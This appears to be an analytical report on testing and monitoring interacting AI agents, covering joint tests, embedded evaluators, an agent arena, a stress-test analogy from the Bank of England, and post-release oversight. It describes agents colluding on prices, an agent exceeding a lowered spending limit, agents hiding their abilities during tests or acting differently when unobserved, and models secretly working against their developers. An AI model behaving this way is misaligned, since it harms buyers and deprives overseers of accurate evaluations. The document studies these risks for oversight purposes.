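The first is to agree, before the test starts, on what counts as a failure. The participants sometimes disagreed about the same transcript, for example over whether an agent can safely send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing that person's name. In a joint test, the answer could determine which company's agent is blamed, and each company would know which answer suited it.

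AI judges also need close checking. One judge's verdicts differed from people's in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other's differed in 23% to 41%. One agent received a request to move money from stolen accounts to a personal account, and the judges classified the request as harmless. The judges were usually more lenient than people, so a joint test that relied on them would probably miss some harm.

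The simulated tools kept the agents from doing real damage, but they also revealed to some agents that they were in a simulation. One of them invented personal details for a fake identity, as it had been told to, then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically". The tools also differed from the real ones. A simulated version of GitHub's search didn't accept some common search terms, so agents that used the site's normal conventions got errors.

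With the better model, the agents handled an average of only 46% of the fraud and leak tasks safely, and with the other model, 23%. The best scores in the earlier exercise, where models only answered questions, were about 99%, though the comparison is rough because the tasks and models differed. Some of the failures also had little to do with safety. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks, often because they used tools badly. A group test has to separate these errors from misconduct, or an agent's failure to use a tool such as a calendar will be counted as conflict between agents.

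For the hacking tests, the UK's AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia each ran the same baseline and then changed different settings. One of the benchmarks they used was a version created by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Most changes made little difference, and the choice of benchmark mattered most. One model used up its budget of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts on the harder benchmark, yet doubling the budget hardly helped. A tester who saw only that the agent had run out of tokens would have wrongly concluded that it mainly needed a larger budget.

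Repeating each task ten times instead of five also did little to reduce the uncertainty in the average score. Using five repeats would save money in a large joint test that measures averages, but ruling out a rare failure would still take hundreds of runs.

The network has since changed its name and now focuses on the science of measuring and evaluating advanced AI, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. A fourth exercise that tests how agents interact with each other would fit that purpose well. It could start with publicly available models, since developers have reportedly refused to let even the UK's AISI test some new ones.

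### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Since September 2026, developers have given some outsiders much better access. Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. On September 29, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord. According to NPR, they promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. These promises concern each company's own systems and practices.

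Anthropic first chose the consultancy Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't do other significant business with the companies they assess.

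This conflict of interest would be worse in a joint test. If Anthropic paid an evaluator who then blamed OpenAI's agent for a failure, OpenAI would have good reason to doubt the result. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money, and that funding arrangement would suit a joint test better. But CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that nobody has settled how to fund evaluators, how much access they should have or whom they should report to.

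In October, Anthropic gave METR's researchers laptops, office space and access to internal tools. METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, according to Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove certain kinds of information, such as sensitive customer data, and METR can tell readers about the removal.

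OpenAI signed its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can't have evidence removed merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised.

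Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice. Its four questions cover training, safety tests, use inside the company and whether a model's reasoning would reveal such behaviour. A model can do well on all four and still collude with Claude on prices, since collusion would benefit the seller using it.

Embedded evaluators could still solve a problem that has made joint tests difficult. When two agents clash, an independent team inside each company could search the private reasoning of that company's model for the cause. Neither company would have to rely on its rival's explanation or show its rival the full reasoning.

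METR is especially well placed for this because it has agreements with both companies. It would need permission to use what it learned at one company in a test involving the other, and its staff would have to keep each company's secrets from the other. It would probably also need more people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that METR's six researchers can't audit a company like Anthropic, and says that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners.

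Employees may also be nervous about talking to evaluators who work with rival developers. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, a joint test would need clear rules about what staff may say.

### An arena for competing agents

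The clearest move towards testing interaction comes from ARIA, a British public agency that funds research. It is spending nearly £50 million on a programme to help agents coordinate securely on people's behalf. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* describes the programme's centrepiece, a physical space in the UK where agents will run organisations in a small economy. They will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Some teams will compete to run successful organisations, while others will earn rewards for finding weaknesses.

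ARIA first planned to open the arena in the third quarter of 2026 and now expects to do so in early 2027. Competing teams will probably bring agents that run on several developers' models, although the description doesn't require this. The arena would show which agents do well among unfamiliar agents and how attackers exploit them. It might be less useful for learning why, because the strongest teams will keep changing their agents in response to each other.

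Competition could also reward collusion, since a team can run a successful organisation by colluding with another. The organisers would have to penalise this even when both teams benefit.

Schmidt Sciences is funding research on the risks of large numbers of interacting agents deployed by different organisations. The research may produce better methods, but neither programme gives anyone the power to delay a release.

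### The Bank of England's test of a whole market

Financial regulators have a comparable problem, and in 2023 the Bank of England tried to solve it. An ordinary stress test checks whether one bank would survive a shock, but it can't show what happens when banks, pension schemes and hedge funds all react at once and each reaction changes the market for the others.

The Bank of England (2024) asked around 50 firms how they would respond to the same imaginary crisis. Together, the firms accounted for over 60% of turnover in gilts (British government bonds). In the scenario, interest rates on gilts rise by 1.15 percentage points over ten working days, the prices of riskier assets fall and a hedge fund collapses.

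The exercise had two rounds. In the first, which began in November 2023, each firm worked out its losses day by day and told the Bank what it would do and why. The Bank combined the answers, scaled them up to represent firms that hadn't taken part, and looked for incompatible plans.

It found an important mismatch between firms' plans. Many investment firms planned to raise cash through repo, a kind of short-term loan secured on bonds, but the banks planned to tighten their terms and generally didn't intend to lend these firms more. Each plan looked reasonable, but the investment firms were relying on money they wouldn't get.

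For the second round, the Bank made the scenario worse to reflect what the firms had said they would do. It increased the losses on corporate bonds, made repo harder to get and asked the firms to reconsider. It also discussed with them where they had misjudged each other.

The firms' reactions made the initial shock worse. Pension schemes, insurers and other investors had to find about £94 billion to cover losses on their positions. The gilt market coped, partly because funds used by pension schemes had built up larger reserves after a crisis in 2022. But the market for sterling corporate bonds seized up, because firms wanted to sell much faster than others were willing to buy. Some of the sellers were pension schemes raising cash so that the same funds could rebuild their reserves above the level regulators wanted. Rebuilding the reserves that made these funds safer therefore put pressure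 on a different market. Foulger (2024) describes in *The SWES*, a speech about the exercise, how behaviour that is rational for each firm can combine into a risk for all of them.

No firm passed or failed. The Bank was already preparing to lend directly to some investment firms in a crisis, and the exercise strengthened the case for doing so. The Pensions Regulator agreed to look at ways to collect better data. The exercise had consequences even though no single firm was at fault, because authorities could change the conditions for everyone.

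### Would the same method work for agents?

Developers or deployers could copy the two rounds without sharing their agents. Suppose six firms' purchasing agents each order 1,500 units a month from a supplier that can make 10,000. A coordinator tells each firm that a shortage is possible, and each firm runs its own agent privately and reports only the order. If every agent orders 50% extra to be safe, the total rises from 9,000 to 13,500, which is more than the supplier can make.

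In the second round, the coordinator tells the firms that the supplier will fill only 74% of each order. An agent that still wants 2,250 units has to order about 3,040. Total orders reach about 18,200, twice the normal level, although no firm needs more parts than before. In a test of one agent, the larger order would look like nothing more than a sensible precaution.

Agents are better test subjects than the Bank's firms in one respect, because a tester can run an agent 300 times instead of asking what it would do. A firm's staff can say what they would do in a crisis but may do something else.

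The method works less well when agents talk to each other. Two rounds are enough to find a shortage, but a negotiation of 200 messages would need up to 200 rounds, so the firms might as well connect their agents directly. The coordinator also has to summarise all the agents' behaviour in a few numbers, such as a price or a percentage, which would not show a threat, a lie or a malicious instruction in the text of a message.

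The Bank also knew which firms to ask. Regulators that already dealt with them helped it choose a group that represented the market, and it could estimate what the rest would do. A marketplace could do the same with its registered sellers, but nobody has a comparable list of the agents on the open internet.

The results of financial tests go out of date too. The Bank of England used firms' positions on October 31, 2023, when hedge funds were lending more cash than they borrowed in the gilt repo market. During 2024, before the Bank published the results, they became large net borrowers. The Bank therefore advises against reading the numbers as a forecast and places more weight on what it learned about firms' behaviour. It plans to update the findings, and its *Financial Stability Report* (2025) lists a further exercise on private markets. But a developer can replace a model overnight, so tests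 of agents would need repeating far more often.

### The case for watching agents after release

Some environments may change too much for any advance test to be very useful. Reid and colleagues give the example of an agent that books reservations. It passes a test in a marketplace with a handful of other booking agents. Six months later, the market has changed, partly because the tested agent joined it. Dozens of agents from many companies now compete for the same places, and they have adapted to each other.

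An alternative is to make agents identifiable, keep records of what they do, and be ready to stop them. Under shared rules, Reid and colleagues would require:

- **Identity:** every agent has a link to a person or organisation that others can check.
- **Records:** each firm cryptographically signs a log of its agents' actions. This doesn't prove that the log is true, but it records that the firm vouched for it.
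- **Incident reports:** a firm tells the others when something goes wrong, so they don't have to discover the same failure themselves.
- **Market-wide monitoring:** the operator looks for patterns that no single firm can see, such as sellers that always raise prices together.
- **Brakes:** the operator can delay transactions or suspend trading.

Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, already lets a shop and the banks involved see that an agent rather than the cardholder made a purchase. A bank could therefore count how many disputed payments came from agents, without any developer's cooperation.

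Monitoring has also found collusion in a real market. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that began using pricing algorithms. In places with two or three competing stations, profit margins rose by roughly 36%, although the algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. These weren't language models, but the researchers found the problem in ordinary market data, after drivers had already paid the higher prices.

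In another of Reid and colleagues' examples, a company authorises its agent to spend $20,000, then notices that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its limit only once, when the negotiation started several days earlier, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Advance tests are unlikely to catch this problem, because testers would have to think of including an employee who corrects a mistake halfway through. A cooling-off period would let the company cancel the deal.

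Monitoring is also more likely than testing to find rare failures. Suppose a failure occurs in one of every 100,000 negotiations. A test of 300 runs has about a 0.3% chance of finding it. A platform that handles a million negotiations a day would have about ten cases daily, which it could find if its monitoring can recognise them.

### Where monitoring falls short

Outside marketplaces, most of the infrastructure is missing. The technical standards for proving an agent's identity are mature, but no widely trusted organisation issues the credentials. Companies that sell agents can issue them to their own products, but people who run agents on their own computers have no equivalent issuer. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could link more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook to only about 17,000 people, or nearly 90 each. Without reliable identities, an agent that cheats can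 return under another name or invent customers to vouch for it.

Reid and colleagues compare the lack of a credential issuer for agents to a gap that Let's Encrypt filled for websites by automatically issuing free security certificates, which nearly everyone adopted. No organisation has the money and standing to do the same for agents. One that did would also need a quick way to tell everyone when a credential was no longer valid.

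Stopping a harmful interaction is also a problem. A marketplace can suspend trading on its own site, but a malicious instruction may spread through several marketplaces and the tools they share. Reid and colleagues note that operators have no forum for coordinating a halt, and that it isn't clear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted everyone's business. Joint tests on the open internet face the same lack of authority, but they can be run before anything has spread.

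Monitoring can also be slow to establish causes. If prices rise after two sellers adopt new agents, the agents may be colluding, or the sellers' costs may have gone up. A tester can investigate by running the same market again with one agent replaced. A marketplace can't do that with real sales, although it could introduce new agents in some product categories first and compare prices there with prices in the other categories.

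The biggest advantage of testing is that it can find dangerous interactions without hurting anyone. For example, developers could learn in a simulation that two hospital suppliers' agents would block each other during an emergency. They can also test combinations that aren't yet in use, including models they haven't released. By the time monitoring finds a dangerous pairing, thousands of firms may depend on both agents.

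Neither method can prove that an agent is incapable of something harmful. One example can show that an agent is able to deceive its partners, but a capable agent may hide that ability during a test and use it later. Reid and colleagues suggest telling an agent in some runs that nobody is monitoring it and checking whether it behaves differently. A platform can use the same check after release.

For a marketplace with known members, it makes sense to both test agents together and monitor them in use. Testers would learn from the marketplace's records which pairings are common and which produce the most disputes, and the operator would learn from the tests what to look for. Firms can't know which agents theirs will meet on the open internet, so there they have more reason to rely on identity checks, limits on what an agent can do, and the ability to stop it.

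### Who has to act on a bad result

A test result is useful only if someone can do something about it. The right person depends on what went wrong.

| What the test finds | Who could act | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One agent copes badly with many partners | Its developer or deployer | Retrain the model, or change its instructions |
| Two agents fail only with each other | Either deployer, or the platform | Change one agent, or keep them apart |
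| Sellers' agents keep prices high without breaking a rule | The marketplace or a competition authority | Change how sellers see and set prices |
| Many buyers' agents rush to the same supplier | The marketplace or the supplier | Delay or limit orders |

When two agents fail only with each other, each firm may wait for the other to pay for the repair. A marketplace could avoid this by requiring the firm that changed its agent most recently to act first. The rule would be quick to apply, because the records would show which firm that was. But it could be unfair when a new agent behaves well and the established agent is at fault, so the new agent's developer should be able to appeal.

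Collusion is harder to prevent because it makes the firms involved more money. Reid and colleagues therefore want shared rules that require everyone to adopt controls. In their example, if monitoring shows a seller's agent reasoning about matching rivals' price increases, the seller must tell the marketplace and withdraw the agent. In case that monitoring misses the problem, the marketplace also looks for matching price increases and automatically suspends the agents involved.

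A joint test could trigger the same response before the agents start trading. The marketplace would need to announce its limits in advance, such as a rule that no group of sellers' agents may keep prices more than 10% above the competitive level in the sandbox. It would also have to decide what happens to agents already in use when a newcomer pushes a group over the limit. If it rejects only the newcomer, it may protect the existing sellers from competition.

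Developers could use the results too, but each would have to decide on its own whether to delay or restrict a model, because deciding together may breach competition law. The White House accord, as NPR describes it, doesn't require them to delay or restrict a model because of a joint test, and the laws that apply to them concern each developer's own model. If a test found that Claude and GPT agents collude on the open internet, where no marketplace sets the rules, Anthropic and OpenAI could each reply that its own agent had done what its user asked.
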